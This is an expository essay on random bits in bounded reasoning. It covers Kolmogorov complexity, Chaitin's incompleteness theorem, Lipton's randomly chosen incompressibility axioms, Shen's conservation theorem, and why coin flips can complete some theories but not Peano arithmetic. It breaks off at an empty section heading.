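# Random bits in bounded reasoning: random axioms, logical inductors and the case for randomised belief

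## What does it mean for a reasoner to use random bits?

A bounded reasoner is a reasoner with limited computing time, limited memory, or both. Every program that runs on a real machine is a bounded reasoner, and so is every person. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, anyone with a body has an imperfect memory and can process information only with limited speed and power. A random bit is the outcome of a fair coin flip, independent of everything the reasoner already has. Programmers routinely give their programs random bits, often with good results. Could a reasoner also use them to form beliefs, for instance to settle mathematical questions that its axioms leave open, or to make forecasts that an opponent cannot exploit?

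Research on reasoners that use random bits comes from mathematical logic, computability theory, forecasting and decision theory. Much of it uses arithmetic as the test case, because logicians know precisely what a reasoner cannot do there without random bits.

### Formal theories and Gödel's theorem

A formal theory has a precisely specified language, a set of axioms, and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier lines by one of the rules, and its last line is a theorem. A machine can check a proof line by line. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and a handful of axioms fix how these behave. PA also has the induction scheme: for every property that the language can express, if 0 has the property, and x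 + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. The scheme gives infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but a machine can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

A program decides an infinite set if it correctly answers yes or no for any candidate member. A weaker requirement is that a program can list the members one by one, in which case the set is recursively enumerable (r.e.). The theorems of PA are r.e. because a program can run through all finite lists of formulas, check whether each is a proof, and print the last line of each one that is. Every theorem eventually appears, but someone waiting for a sentence that is not a theorem will wait forever without learning from the output that it won't appear, and in fact no program decides which sentences are theorems of PA.

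Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. In Rosser's version, any consistent theory (one that never proves both a sentence and its negation) with an r.e. set of axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language has a sentence the theory neither proves nor refutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the proof constructs this sentence mechanically from a specification of the theory. Adding the sentence as an axiom doesn't make the theory complete, because the new theory is again r.e. and has an undecided sentence of its own. PA does have completions, which are consistent extensions that settle every sentence. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is one, but no program can list the sentences of any completion of PA.

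All of this concerns programs that run without outside help. In the online discussion *Attempts to work around Goedel’s theorem by using randomness*, one participant observed that it would not contradict Gödel's theorem to have a randomised method for generating axioms that are likely to be true and likely to settle some concrete question. It is harder to determine whether such a method exists.

Many of the sentences at stake are Π₁ statements (read "pi-one"), which claim that some mechanical search never succeeds. An example is the claim that x² + y² = 3 has no solution in whole numbers, since a program could try every pair in turn and would never find one that works. If a Π₁ statement is false, the search ends, and PA can turn the successful search into a disproof. If it is true, the search runs forever, and PA may or may not be able to prove the statement. PA can easily prove that x² +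 y² = 3 has no solution, but it cannot prove this for some other equations that also have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that for any r.e. theory of this sort that never falsely proves that a search succeeds, some equation has no solutions but the theory cannot prove it.

This lopsidedness makes it risky to add axioms on a guess. PA refutes every false Π₁ statement, so adding even one as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language.

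### Strings with no short description

A string of a thousand zeros has a short description, but a string that records a thousand coin flips usually has none much shorter than itself. Andrey Kolmogorov made this difference precise by measuring the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The program gets no input and may run for any length of time.

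A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the reason to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that includes its own unpacking program. Suppose v is an interpreter for another language V, written in the chosen language U. Putting v in front of any V-program makes it a U-program, so the complexity of a string x in U is at most its complexity in V plus the length of v, which is the same for every x.

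Fewer than 1 in 2^c of the n-bit strings have complexity below n − c, because there are too few short programs to produce more. There is one string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so there are 1 + 2 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1 strings shorter than m bits. Each of them, read as a program, outputs at most one string. Setting m = n − c, fewer than 2^(n−c) strings can have complexity below n − c, out of the 2^n strings of length n.

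If n = 1000 and c = 20, fewer than 2^980 of the 2^1000 strings have a program shorter than 980 bits, which is fewer than one in 2^20, or 1,048,576. A thousand flips of a fair coin therefore have less than one chance in a million of producing a string with complexity below 980. This bound depends only on c, so it is the same for a million flips with c = 20, and it halves each time c increases by one. It also holds for any programming language, as long as the language is chosen before the flips.

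The statement "C(x) ≥ 980", for a particular string x, is a Π₁ statement. The search for a counterexample runs all programs shorter than 980 bits in parallel and waits for one of them to print x. The search eventually finds such a program if one exists, but otherwise it never ends. No general method can replace it, since Shen proves that no program computes C. PA is limited too, because by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin it can prove lower bounds on complexity only up to some fixed number. So a person who generates x by tossing a coin can, within a few minutes, become almost certain of a mathematical fact that, for long enough strings, PA cannot prove.

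### Three meanings of "random"

So far, the argument has used "random" to describe the flips, but the word could also describe the strings. These are different properties, and a bounded reasoner has to distinguish both from a third.

An outcome may be random because of how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* calls this chance, and treats it as a property of the process rather than the result. A coin placed heads up on a table looks the same as a coin that landed heads, but only the second shows heads by chance. A fair coin can produce any sequence, including a thousand heads in a row. That run has probability 2^−1000, the same as every other sequence of that length, and would be a product of chance despite having a very short description.

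A string may also be random in itself, or incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string outputs it. Lipton (2011), in *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness*, distinguishes this intrinsic randomness from being random "as an outcome". By the counting bound, flipping coins yields an incompressible string with high probability, but such strings can also be defined without chance. There are 2^1000 strings of 1000 bits and only 2^1000 − 1 shorter programs, so at least one of the strings has complexity 1000 or more, and the alphabetically first such string is fully determined. However, no program can find the corresponding string for every length n. Given n, which takes about log n bits to specify, such a program would output a string of complexity at least n, which is a contradiction once n is large.

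Randomness can also mean unpredictability. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, proposes to understand randomness in general as the unpredictability of a process. For bounded reasoners, we must also specify who the process is unpredictable to. A sequence is pseudorandom if a deterministic rule produces it but no predictor within a stated resource limit can foresee it. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. If the generator is good, a predictor with realistic computing time guesses the next bit hardly better than chance. A predictor with unlimited time could try all 2^256 seeds against the bits already seen and then work out the rest.

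The million bits are also highly compressible, because a program containing the seed and the generator, perhaps ten thousand bits long, can output them. Lipton, whose method turns coin flips into axioms about complexity, therefore insists on real randomness and rejects even very strong pseudorandomness. The axiom "C(x) ≥ 999,980" is almost certainly true if x records a million flips, but false if x came from the generator. Adding the false axiom to PA makes the theory inconsistent, although a bounded reasoner might never find the contradiction.

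Other uses require less. Icard (2019) notes in *Why Be Random?* that fooling an adversary requires unpredictability, whereas assigning patients in a medical trial requires a method uncorrelated with their traits; for some tasks, it is enough to check whether a clock's second hand is on an odd or even second.

### Where the coins can enter

Coins can enter a reasoner through its axioms, through its observations, or through the procedure by which it forms beliefs.

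A reasoner can use random bits to choose an axiom, an approach that Lipton proposed and *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) analyses. The reasoner flips a coin 1000 times to get a string x, then adds to PA the incompressibility axiom "C(x) ≥ 980" for that x. It does this once, before any reasoning starts, and then proves theorems in the ordinary way from a theory that has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing a falsehood.

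A reasoner can instead receive the flips as data. Suppose its language has a name for each flip, and each day it learns a new sentence, such as "flip 17 landed heads". It gave that sentence probability 1/2 the day before and now gives it probability 1. This tells it about a coin and adds no arithmetical axiom to PA. (Logical inductors, algorithms that price mathematical sentences much as a market prices shares, can take in coin flips like this.) After seeing a thousand flips, the reasoner may think it very probable that the string they form has complexity at least 980. It can revise that belief, whereas a reasoner that adopted the sentence as an axiom could not. The one-in-a-million bound describes the flips before they land, and a reasoner that then sees a thousand heads in a row should drop the belief at once.

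Icard describes a guesser with almost no memory. It watches a biased coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and it can store only its current guess. It starts with 99% and switches to 90% when it sees tails. The best guesser of this size without random bits then stays at 90% for ever. The randomised guesser instead returns to 99% with a probability of about 0.03 each time it later sees heads. It could do this by flipping a fair coin five times and returning only if every flip lands heads, which has a chance of 1 in 32. The guesser holds no beliefs about these five flips and forgets them immediately. They affect only which guess it moves to next.

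In all these cases, a randomised algorithm is a deterministic algorithm f(x, r) that takes the question x and, as an extra input, a string r of coin flips. For any fixed r the algorithm is deterministic, so a reasoner that uses ten flips is choosing at random among at most 2^10 = 1024 deterministic reasoners. A contributor to *Attempts to work around Goedel’s theorem by using randomness* complained that people who speak of "randomised algorithms" count the coin as part of the algorithm and so hide that it is an input.

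An example from the same discussion shows why it helps to write r as an explicit input. Someone makes two copies of a reasoner and asks each to output one bit, with a prize if the bits differ. If the copies are deterministic and have identical inputs, they output the same bit and always lose. If each copy flips its own coin, they win half the time, because the coins can give them different inputs. If they shared one coin, they would still have identical inputs and always lose, even though the coin would be just as random.

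### Random beliefs and random acts

Most of the philosophical literature on coin-flipping is about acts. Icard's opening case is a driver who approaches a stop sign at an empty intersection and worries about a hidden patrol officer. Suppose she puts the chance of an officer at 0.1 and lets a coin decide whether she stops. Formally, she chooses from the probability distributions over a set of actions A, rather than from A itself. Game theorists call such choices mixed strategies, and Zollman (2020) discusses their standing in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*. The coin makes the driver's action random, but her belief about the officer stays at 0.1 throughout.

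To randomise the belief, she would have to let the coin set the estimate itself, for example at 0.05 on heads and 0.15 on tails. A random belief is also different from an uncertain one. Suppose an event will happen with chance 1/2, independently of the reasoner's coin. A reasoner that always reports 1/2 is uncertain, but its belief isn't random. It is off by 1/2 every time, so its squared error is always 1/4. A reasoner that flips its coin and reports 0 or 1 has a random belief. It is exactly right half the time and completely wrong the other half, so its average squared error is 1/2, twice that of the first reasoner.

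The distinction between randomising beliefs and randomising acts is less clear when a belief is announced publicly. A weather forecaster might privately settle on 34% and toss a coin to choose between announcing 30% and 40%. The announcement is an act that other people can respond to. This matters because one of the best-known reasons for randomising acts depends on an opponent. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who will learn your strategy, but not the draw itself, before moving, the safe choice is to play each option with probability 1/3. An opponent can't exploit a belief that nobody else sees or predicts, so randomising it needs a different justification.

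## Can randomly chosen axioms prove anything new?

Suppose we flip a coin many times and add to PA an axiom saying that the resulting string is incompressible. The axiom is very likely to be true, and the new theory nearly always proves some truth that PA does not. But if we choose a sentence that PA can't prove before flipping the coin, the new axiom has almost no chance of making that sentence provable.

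### Chaitin's theorem

The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" has ten words, so it seems to define a number that no phrase that short can define. Bertrand Russell credited this paradox to G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. Chaitin's theorem avoids the objection that "definable" is vague by replacing "not definable in under eleven words" with "provably of complexity greater than L", which is precise because a program can check proofs.

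Suppose that PA proves "C(x) > L" for some string x and some large number L. Consider a program that goes through all the proofs in PA, stops at the first one that ends in a sentence of the form "C(x) > L", and prints that x. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, adds up its length. The part that generates and checks proofs takes U bits, however large L is. Writing down L takes about log₂ L bits, and joining the pieces takes a small number K. If

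U + log₂ L + K < L,

the program is shorter than L bits, and it prints a string that supposedly has no program that short. So PA has proved a false Π₁ statement, which it also refutes. If PA is consistent, then, it proves no sentence of the form "C(x) > L" once L satisfies the inequality, and every large enough L does.

The limit is surprisingly low. At Baez's request, the programmer Bruce Smith guessed that U for PA would be a few thousand bytes in a reasonable programming language. If U + K is 4,000 bytes, or 32,000 bits, then L = 32,016 is large enough, because writing it in binary takes 15 bits and 32,015 is less than 32,016. On that estimate, PA cannot prove that any particular 100,000-bit string has complexity of at least 99,980, although all but about one in a million of them do.

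Bienvenu and colleagues mention another proof that doesn't use the search. With a standard self-reference technique, one can write a program p such that, for every string x, PA cannot refute the claim that p prints x. In fact p never halts, but PA cannot prove this. If p is k bits long, PA cannot refute the claim that a given string has a k-bit program, so it cannot prove that any string has complexity above k.

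Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, read the theorem as a statement about information: n bits of axioms cannot prove that a particular string has complexity greater than n + c, where c doesn't depend on the axioms. The survey *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports Panu Raatikainen's objection that the limit depends heavily on the programming language used to define complexity. That is a good reason not to treat the limit as a measure of how much information a theory contains. For random axioms, it is enough that a limit exists once the language is fixed.

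*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that an algorithm can calculate a suitable limit L from a description of a theory. But no algorithm can then produce, for every consistent r.e. theory with basic arithmetic, a particular string whose complexity exceeds L. A person can almost always produce one by flipping a coin L + 21 times. By the counting bound, the chance that the resulting string has complexity L or less is below one in 2^20.

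### Lipton's proposal

In a March 2011 blog post, Lipton proposed adding many incompressibility axioms of the form "C(r) ≥ n − k", each for a fresh string r of n coin flips, with as many different lengths n as possible. Each axiom is false with probability at most 2^−k. If k were fixed, the sum of these probabilities would grow without limit as axioms were added, so Lipton lets k grow slowly with n.

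His choice is k = 2 log₂ n + d, where d is a constant. (He also allows a constant for the choice of programming language, which makes no difference here.) The axiom for length n is then false with probability at most 1/(2^d n²). Adding this up over every length from 1 to infinity gives

(1/2^d)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/(6 · 2^d),

or about 1.64/2^d. With d = 20, there is less than a two-in-a-million chance that the infinite list contains any falsehood. The allowances are small compared with the strings. For a thousand flips, k is about 40, so the axiom puts the complexity at 960 or more, and for a million flips it is about 60.

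No program can list an infinite set of such axioms if they are all true. If one did, adding its output to PA would give an r.e. theory that proves only truths and proves arbitrarily large lower bounds on complexity, which Chaitin's theorem forbids. A short program could also run the supposed program until it reached an axiom about a string longer than a billion bits, then print that string. The string would therefore be highly compressible, and the axiom would be false. Chaitin proved more generally that any r.e. set of incompressible strings is finite. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) points out that no program can list, without error, infinitely many exact values of the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any program can compute.

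The infinite theory therefore owes its existence to the coins. A reasoner that has flipped only finitely many coins has only finitely many new axioms, though, and its theory is still r.e. and still incomplete. (Completing PA by coin flips would be a much more ambitious project.)

Lipton asked which sentences such a theory proves with probability at least 1/2. The possibilities he saw ranged from a rather dull theory, whose new theorems are all facts about the complexity of particular strings, to one that also proves something like the consistency of PA. The consistency of PA is a Π₁ statement, since it claims that a search for a proof of a contradiction never succeeds. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove it unless PA is inconsistent. The mathematician Cristian Calude had told Lipton that he expected only facts about particular strings.

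Alexander Shen posted an answer in the comments the next day. He had discussed the idea in a 2006 talk, where he noted that the chance of proving an interesting new statement this way is negligible. Shen (2011) wrote up the argument in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, and Bienvenu and colleagues later developed it.

### Paying for random axioms

The scheme applies to many properties besides complexity. A reasoner may use any finite set A and any property R, as long as it has already proved that at most a fraction δ of the members of A lack R. It then draws a member x of A at random and adds "x has property R" as an axiom. In Lipton's case, A is the set of n-bit strings, R is the property of having complexity at least n − c, and δ is 2^−c.

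Each draw has a probability of error, δ, which is subtracted from the reasoner's initial capital ε, the total probability of error it is willing to treat as negligible. If ε is 2^−18, about four in a million, the reasoner can draw four incompressibility axioms with a δ of 2^−20 each. After that it can still deduce consequences, because ordinary deduction uses no capital, but it cannot make another draw with the same δ.

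The reasoner can choose each step based on earlier draws, so its plan is a tree. At the root it has PA and the full capital. An ordinary deduction leads to a single next node. A random step branches into one node for each member of A, each with its own new axiom and δ less capital. An actual run follows one path from the root to a leaf, choosing at random wherever the tree branches. Bienvenu and colleagues call the whole tree a proof strategy and do not require it to be computable. Their results therefore hold even for a planner with unlimited mathematical insight who can't foresee the random draws. Such a planner would gain nothing by drawing from a set with one carefully chosen member, because the rules require a proof in advance that the member has the property, which makes the new axiom redundant.

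The soundness theorem limits the danger. If a strategy starts with capital ε, the theory it ends with contains a false statement with probability at most ε. It is tempting to prove this by adding up the prices along a path. But the possible bad draws differ from branch to branch, so the proof works backwards from the leaves instead. Take a node where everything so far is true and the remaining capital is γ. If the next random step costs δ, at most a fraction δ of the branches get a false axiom. On each of the others, by the previous stage of the argument, the chance of a later falsehood is at most γ − δ. The total chance is at most

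δ + (1 − δ)(γ − δ) = γ − δ(γ − δ),

which is no more than γ. Repeating this up to the root gives the theorem.

So a sentence that a strategy proves with probability greater than ε must be true. This looks like a promising way to discover mathematics. If a strategy with a capital of one in a million had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving that PA is consistent, we could conclude that it is.

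### Why a sentence named in advance stays out of reach

No strategy has such a chance, and a case with eight strings shows why. Suppose PA proves that at most one of the eight is compressible, but doesn't settle which. Let φ be a sentence that PA cannot prove, such as its own consistency. If φ followed from the incompressibility of string 3 and also from the incompressibility of string 5, PA could prove φ without any new axiom, because it proves that at least one of the two strings is incompressible. So at most one of the eight possible axioms can lead to φ. A random draw finds that axiom with probability at most 1/8, which is also the upper bound on the probability of drawing a false axiom.

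The argument for 100,000 flips is the same. Call a 100,000-bit string x strong if PA proves "if C(x) ≥ 99,980, then φ". The strong strings are the ones whose axioms would deliver φ. The counting argument about short programs is elementary enough to carry out in PA, so PA proves that fewer than 2^99,980 of the 100,000-bit strings have complexity below 99,980. Now suppose there were at least 2^99,980 strong strings, x₁, x₂, …, x_t. They could not all be compressible, and PA would prove

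C(x₁) ≥ 99,980 or C(x₂) ≥ 99,980 or … or C(x_t) ≥ 99,980.

PA also proves that each of these alternatives implies φ, so it would prove φ. So if φ is not provable in PA, fewer than 2^99,980 of the 2^100,000 strings are strong, and the flips produce a strong string with probability below 2^−20. The proof by cases would be far too long for anyone to write out, but whether a proof exists does not depend on its length. Random axioms may still help by making proofs shorter.

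For strategies with several random steps, Shen repeats the argument at each branching point, working backwards as in the soundness proof. This gives the conservation theorem: if a strategy with initial capital ε proves φ with probability greater than ε, then PA already proves φ. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so the bound extends to Lipton's infinite list. When the chance of a false axiom is two in a million, no sentence that is fixed in advance and unprovable in PA becomes provable with probability 1/2, though Lipton had thought it clear that many would.

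Some strings are strong because their axioms are false. If x is compressible, PA with its axiom is inconsistent and so proves every statement, including φ. The small probability that the theorem allows for proving φ therefore includes these failures as well as any genuine successes. If a reasoner's random axiom proved the consistency of PA, the reasoner would have to ask whether the axiom was false.

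A larger capital raises the chance of proving φ only by allowing more risk. At the extreme, a reasoner could let a coin choose between φ and its negation. PA proves that exactly one of the two is false, so under the rules this draw uses up a capital of 1/2. The reasoner then adds φ with probability 1/2 and a falsehood with probability 1/2. This is just guessing, but the conservation theorem shows that no other use of coins gives a better chance of proving φ with the same capital.

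### New truths that nobody could have named

The 100,000 coin flips almost certainly give the reasoner a new truth, even though every particular sentence has less than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming newly provable. This is possible because the new truth is about whichever of the 2^100,000 possible strings comes up. For any one string y named beforehand, "C(y) ≥ 99,980" is very unlikely to become provable, but the reasoner always adds the sentence for the string that the coins produce as an axiom, which makes it provable.

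Having many questions in mind doesn't help much. For 500 open yes-or-no questions, 1,000 sentences would count as answers. If PA proves none of them, the chance that the random axiom proves any is below 1,000/2^20, or less than one in a thousand. A useful new axiom has to bear on questions that people had some reason to ask, and they could have written down almost all of those before the flips. Calude's expectation about the consistency of PA was correct.

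Random axioms rarely even help to prove one another. Suppose someone flips coins for two strings, x₁ and x₂, and wants to derive the incompressibility of x₂ from that of x₁. Since the flips are independent, we can treat x₂ as chosen first. Its axiom is then fixed before the flips for x₁, so the conservation theorem applies. Bienvenu and colleagues show that, for long enough strings, the derivation is possible with probability at most 2^−c, where c is the allowance in the axioms. The exceptions are rare cases, such as when the strings are identical, or when they differ only in their last bit and the programming language provably gives them the same complexity. For any fixed number of random strings, if the strings are long enough, the axioms are independent of one another except with a probability proportional to 2^−c. Independence here means that PA is consistent with every combination of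 the axioms and their negations.

### Axioms chosen with knowledge

Incompressibility axioms can be powerful when someone who knows the right strings chooses them. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that adding every true sentence of the form "C(x) > n" to PA gives a theory that proves every true Π₁ statement. For example, it proves that PA is consistent, and for every equation with no whole-number solutions, it proves that there are none. The axioms need only give, for each string, a lower bound of at least half its true complexity.

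One well-chosen string of each length also suffices. Let r be the alphabetically first n-bit string with complexity at least n, and add the single axiom "C(r) ≥ n". Every n-bit string before r has a program shorter than n bits, so running all the shorter programs in parallel eventually produces all of these strings. Let B be the number of steps this takes.

Now consider a program p that is shorter than n bits by at least a certain fixed margin, and suppose that it halts, but only after more than B steps. Then p would give us a short description of r:

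- Run p and count its steps.
- Run all programs shorter than n bits for that many steps.
- Print the first n-bit string that none of them has produced.

By that time all the strings before r have appeared, but r never will, so these instructions print r. They are only slightly longer than p, and therefore shorter than n bits, which contradicts the axiom. So p either halts within B steps or never halts. This argument can be formalised in PA, so with the axiom, PA can prove that p never halts from just the value of B and the fact that p is still running after B steps. Every Π₁ statement is equivalent to the claim that some program never halts, so the axiom settles all the true ones that correspond to programs somewhat shorter than n bits. Such axioms for infinitely many lengths settle all true Π₁ statements.

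The argument depends on r being the first incompressible string in alphabetical order. Most incompressible strings have others before them, so someone waiting for all the strings before one of these to appear would wait forever and never find a value for B. Coin flips have a one in 2^n chance of producing r, and no general program can find it.

In 1974, Chaitin had obtained the same power from a different axiom, which states how many programs of length at most n eventually halt. Given that number, one can run all the programs until that many have halted, and then know that the rest never will. The number takes only n + 1 bits to write down. Like r, it encodes the answers to an enormous number of questions in a short string, and nobody can compute it for every n.

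A very large collection of true incompressibility axioms can still be weak. In his 2011 note, Shen asked whether one could add axioms for most strings of every length and still leave a given sentence unprovable. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that one can. For example, given any sentence φ that PA does not prove, one can choose 1,048,575 out of every 1,048,576 strings of each length n from 20 bits up, add the axiom "C(x) ≥ n − 20" for every chosen string x, and still leave φ unprovable.

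The proof uses the disjunction argument again. Suppose that, at some length, adding the axioms for any selection of the required size made φ provable. PA proves that at least that many strings satisfy the bound, so it proves that all the axioms in some selection are true, without identifying which selection. Since φ follows from every selection, it would already have been provable. So at least one selection leaves φ unprovable, and the argument can be repeated at the next length. The choice of strings depends on φ and requires knowing which selections to avoid. Still, the result shows that even an overwhelming majority of the possible axioms, at every length at once, can lack the information in a single axiom about r.

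The exact bound in the axiom matters too. For each length n, we can choose an n-bit string x with complexity within a constant of n and weaken its axiom to "C(x) ≥ n − c log n". For a million-bit string, log n is only about 20. Yet Bienvenu and colleagues show that for some constant c, the weakened axioms for all lengths together no longer prove every true Π₁ statement, even if each x is the alphabetically first incompressible string of its length.

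The proof starts with a sentence φ that PA cannot prove. Any completion of PA assigns a complexity to every string, though not always the correct one. There is a completion in which φ is false and each chosen string's assigned complexity is at least n minus a constant times log n. All the weakened axioms hold in this completion, so they cannot imply φ.

A constant allowance does no such harm. If r is the first n-bit string with complexity at least n − 20, the axiom "C(r) ≥ n − 20" works just as well, with a slightly different margin. Even errors of a factor of two are harmless when the axioms bound the complexity of every string, but a logarithmic error is too large when they cover only one string per length. Bienvenu and colleagues left open exactly which true Π₁ statements are as powerful as the axiom about r, meaning that each proves every true Π₁ statement that is only slightly less complex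 than itself.

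## Can coin flips complete an incomplete theory?

An incompressibility axiom settles little beyond itself. A reasoner with a coin could instead try to settle every sentence of arithmetic. Its answers would form a completion of PA, so they would have to be consistent with PA and with one another, but they would not have to be true. For instance, if PA is consistent, it stays consistent when the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added, so some completions of PA contain that sentence. The conservation theorem therefore leaves open whether coin flips can produce a completion, because it concerns strategies that keep the risk of any falsehood small.

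No program can list a completion of PA, even if it can flip coins. Coin flips do let programs complete some other theories that they otherwise couldn't.

### One fixed target

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved that if a randomised program lists exactly the members of a set S with any probability above zero, then S is recursively enumerable, meaning that a program without coin flips can list it too.

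The proof uses a majority vote. Suppose the randomised program succeeds with probability above 1/2. A deterministic program can simulate it on every possible sequence of flips, for more and more steps, and print a number once the sequences that have produced it have a total probability above 1/2. The deterministic program eventually prints every member of S, because all successful runs print it, and prints nothing else, because only failed runs print numbers outside S and those runs have a total probability below 1/2.

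If the program succeeds only one time in a million, the proof must first raise its chance of success above 1/2. During a successful run, the chance of success given the flips so far tends to 1, except in cases with total probability zero. So there is some finite sequence of opening flips after which the chance is above 1/2. Writing that sequence into the program, in place of its first flips, gives a program that succeeds more than half the time, so the vote can be used. We don't need to know which sequence works, because the theorem claims only that a deterministic program exists.

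The set of true sentences of arithmetic is not recursively enumerable, so a randomised program has probability zero of listing it. The same is true of each individual completion of PA.

### Many acceptable answers

Some people took the 1956 theorem to mean that randomised machines can't solve any problem that deterministic machines can't. But many problems have more than one solution, as Levin points out in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), the English translation of a 1971 dissertation. The simplest example is producing an uncomputable sequence of bits. No deterministic program can do this, but coin flips do it with probability 1, because there are only countably many computable sequences and the flips have zero probability of matching any given one.

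Lipton's infinite list of incompressible strings is another example. Coin flips very probably produce such a list, but no deterministic program can. Janis Barzdin had proved a result of this type by 1969. He showed that there is an infinite set with no infinite r.e. subset, but that a randomised program can produce an infinite subset of it.

Whether a randomised program can succeed can depend heavily on whether its target is fixed in advance. An infinite set of numbers is hyperimmune if its members are so sparse that no computable function bounds the position of the i-th member for every i. Levin proved that a randomised program has probability zero of producing an infinite subset of any particular hyperimmune set. But Rumyantsev and Shen (2013) report in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects and a Computable Version of Lovász Local Lemma* that N. Petri found a randomised program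 that produces some hyperimmune set with positive probability.

Any sentence that PA leaves open can be added as true or as false, and each of the two resulting theories leaves another sentence open, without end. PA therefore has as many completions as there are infinite sequences of coin flips. The 1956 theorem does not exclude a randomised program that always produces a completion, but a different one for every sequence, so that each completion has probability zero.

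### A theory that coins can complete

Coin flips can complete some incomplete theories. Levin's *Forbidden Information* (2013) describes an r.e. theory that has no r.e. completion, together with a computable list of pairs of axioms. Choosing one axiom from each pair by coin flip gives a completion with probability 99%. Barzdin published an equivalent result in 1969, and Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare independently proved it in 1972, stating it in terms of formal theories.

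A theory about light switches shows how this is possible. Its basic sentences have the form "switch n is on", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its other sentences combine these with "and", "or" and "not". Every program also has a number, and program e gets its own block of e + 7 switches. The first program gets 8 switches, the second gets the next 9, and so on. All the programs run in parallel, each on the numbers of the switches in its own block. If program e ever outputs "on" or "off" for every switch in its block, the theory gains the axiom that the block does not have exactly that pattern.

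These axioms are r.e., since a program can list them as the outputs come in. But the theory has no r.e. completion. If a program listed one, we could find the state of any switch by waiting until either "switch n is on" or its negation appeared. This method is a program, with some number e, and it outputs a pattern for block e. The theory has an axiom that forbids that pattern, so the supposed completion is inconsistent.

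Now flip a coin for each switch. The results settle every sentence in the language, and they are consistent with the theory unless some block receives its forbidden pattern. The chance of that is at most

1/2^8 + 1/2^9 + 1/2^10 + … = 1/2^7,

or 1 in 128. So the coins complete the theory with a probability above 99%.

Longer blocks would bring the figure as close to 100% as we like, but never to 100%. Coin flips produce every finite pattern of switches with positive probability, so if they always completed a theory, every finite pattern would be consistent with it. Turning every switch on would then be consistent too, and a program can easily list that completion.

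The theorems of the switch theory hold in more than 99% of random settings of the switches, and the sentences it refutes hold in fewer than 1%. A program can therefore distinguish theorems from refutable sentences by checking whether a sentence holds in more than half of the possible settings of the switches it mentions. However, the sentences the program accepts can't all be true together, so they don't form a completion. The first block must have one of 256 patterns, but for each pattern the program accepts the sentence that the block doesn't have it.

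### Why coins cannot complete PA

A completion of PA lets us compute a function f that outputs only 0 or 1, where f(e) differs from the output of program e run on its own code e whenever that run halts. To compute f(e), we check whether the completion contains the sentence "program e, run on e, halts and outputs 0". If it does, we set f(e) = 1, and otherwise we set f(e) = 0. If the program outputs 0, PA can prove this by going through the computation, so f(e) = 1. If it outputs 1, PA can prove that too, so the completion contains the sentence's negation and f(e) = 0. If the program never halts, either value will do. Conversely, a program can compute a completion of PA from any function of this kind. The textbook chapter *Peano Arithmetic and Π⁰₁-Classes* credits the equivalence to Dana Scott, to Jockusch and Soare, and to unpublished work by Robert Solovay.

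Suppose a randomised program produces a completion of PA with probability above 3/4. We can then write a deterministic program D that, given a code e, simulates the randomised program on all sequences of flips until sequences with total probability above 3/4 have yielded a value for f(e). D then outputs the more probable value among them. D always halts, because the runs that produce a completion have total probability above 3/4.

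Let d be the code of D, and suppose that D outputs 0 when run on d. Then at least half of the runs that D counted gave f(d) = 0, and these have a total probability above 3/8. But every real completion of PA gives f(d) = 1, because f has to disagree with D. So runs with a total probability above 3/8 have failed, which contradicts the assumption that the probability of failure is below 1/4. If D outputs 1, the same contradiction follows with 0 and 1 swapped.

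This rules out any probability above 3/4. It also rules out any smaller positive probability, because we can again write a favourable opening into the program and raise its chance of success above 3/4. (Levin's dissertation proves that this is possible for problems with many solutions too.) The probability that a randomised program produces a completion of PA is therefore zero, as Jockusch and Soare proved in 1972. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) calls this the first example of a problem that no randomised program can solve with positive probability, even though wrong answers can always be detected eventually.

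The switch theory is easier to complete because a program can exclude only one pattern out of at least 256, so most runs survive. In PA, a program can be written to receive a question with only two possible answers and make the more common answer wrong, so at least half of the runs fail on that question alone.

Bienvenu and Porter locate the boundary between these cases. Suppose that, for each n, a function must pick one of q(n) values and avoid whatever the n-th program outputs, where q is computable and grows without limit. With a suitably efficient numbering of the programs, coin flips can produce such a function with positive probability if the sum of the fractions 1/q(n) is finite. If the sum is infinite, the probability is zero. For example, coin flips can succeed with n² options for the n-th choice, but not with only n.

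Completing PA is as hard as any problem of this kind. Suppose a problem has a solution, its answers are infinite sequences of bits, and a program can eventually detect every wrong answer. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) gives a 1962 theorem of Scott's that a program can compute a solution to any such problem from any completion of PA. Completing the switch theory is such a problem, so anyone with a completion of PA could also complete the switch theory. The reverse is false, since coin flips can complete the switch theory but not PA.

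### How quickly the chance disappears

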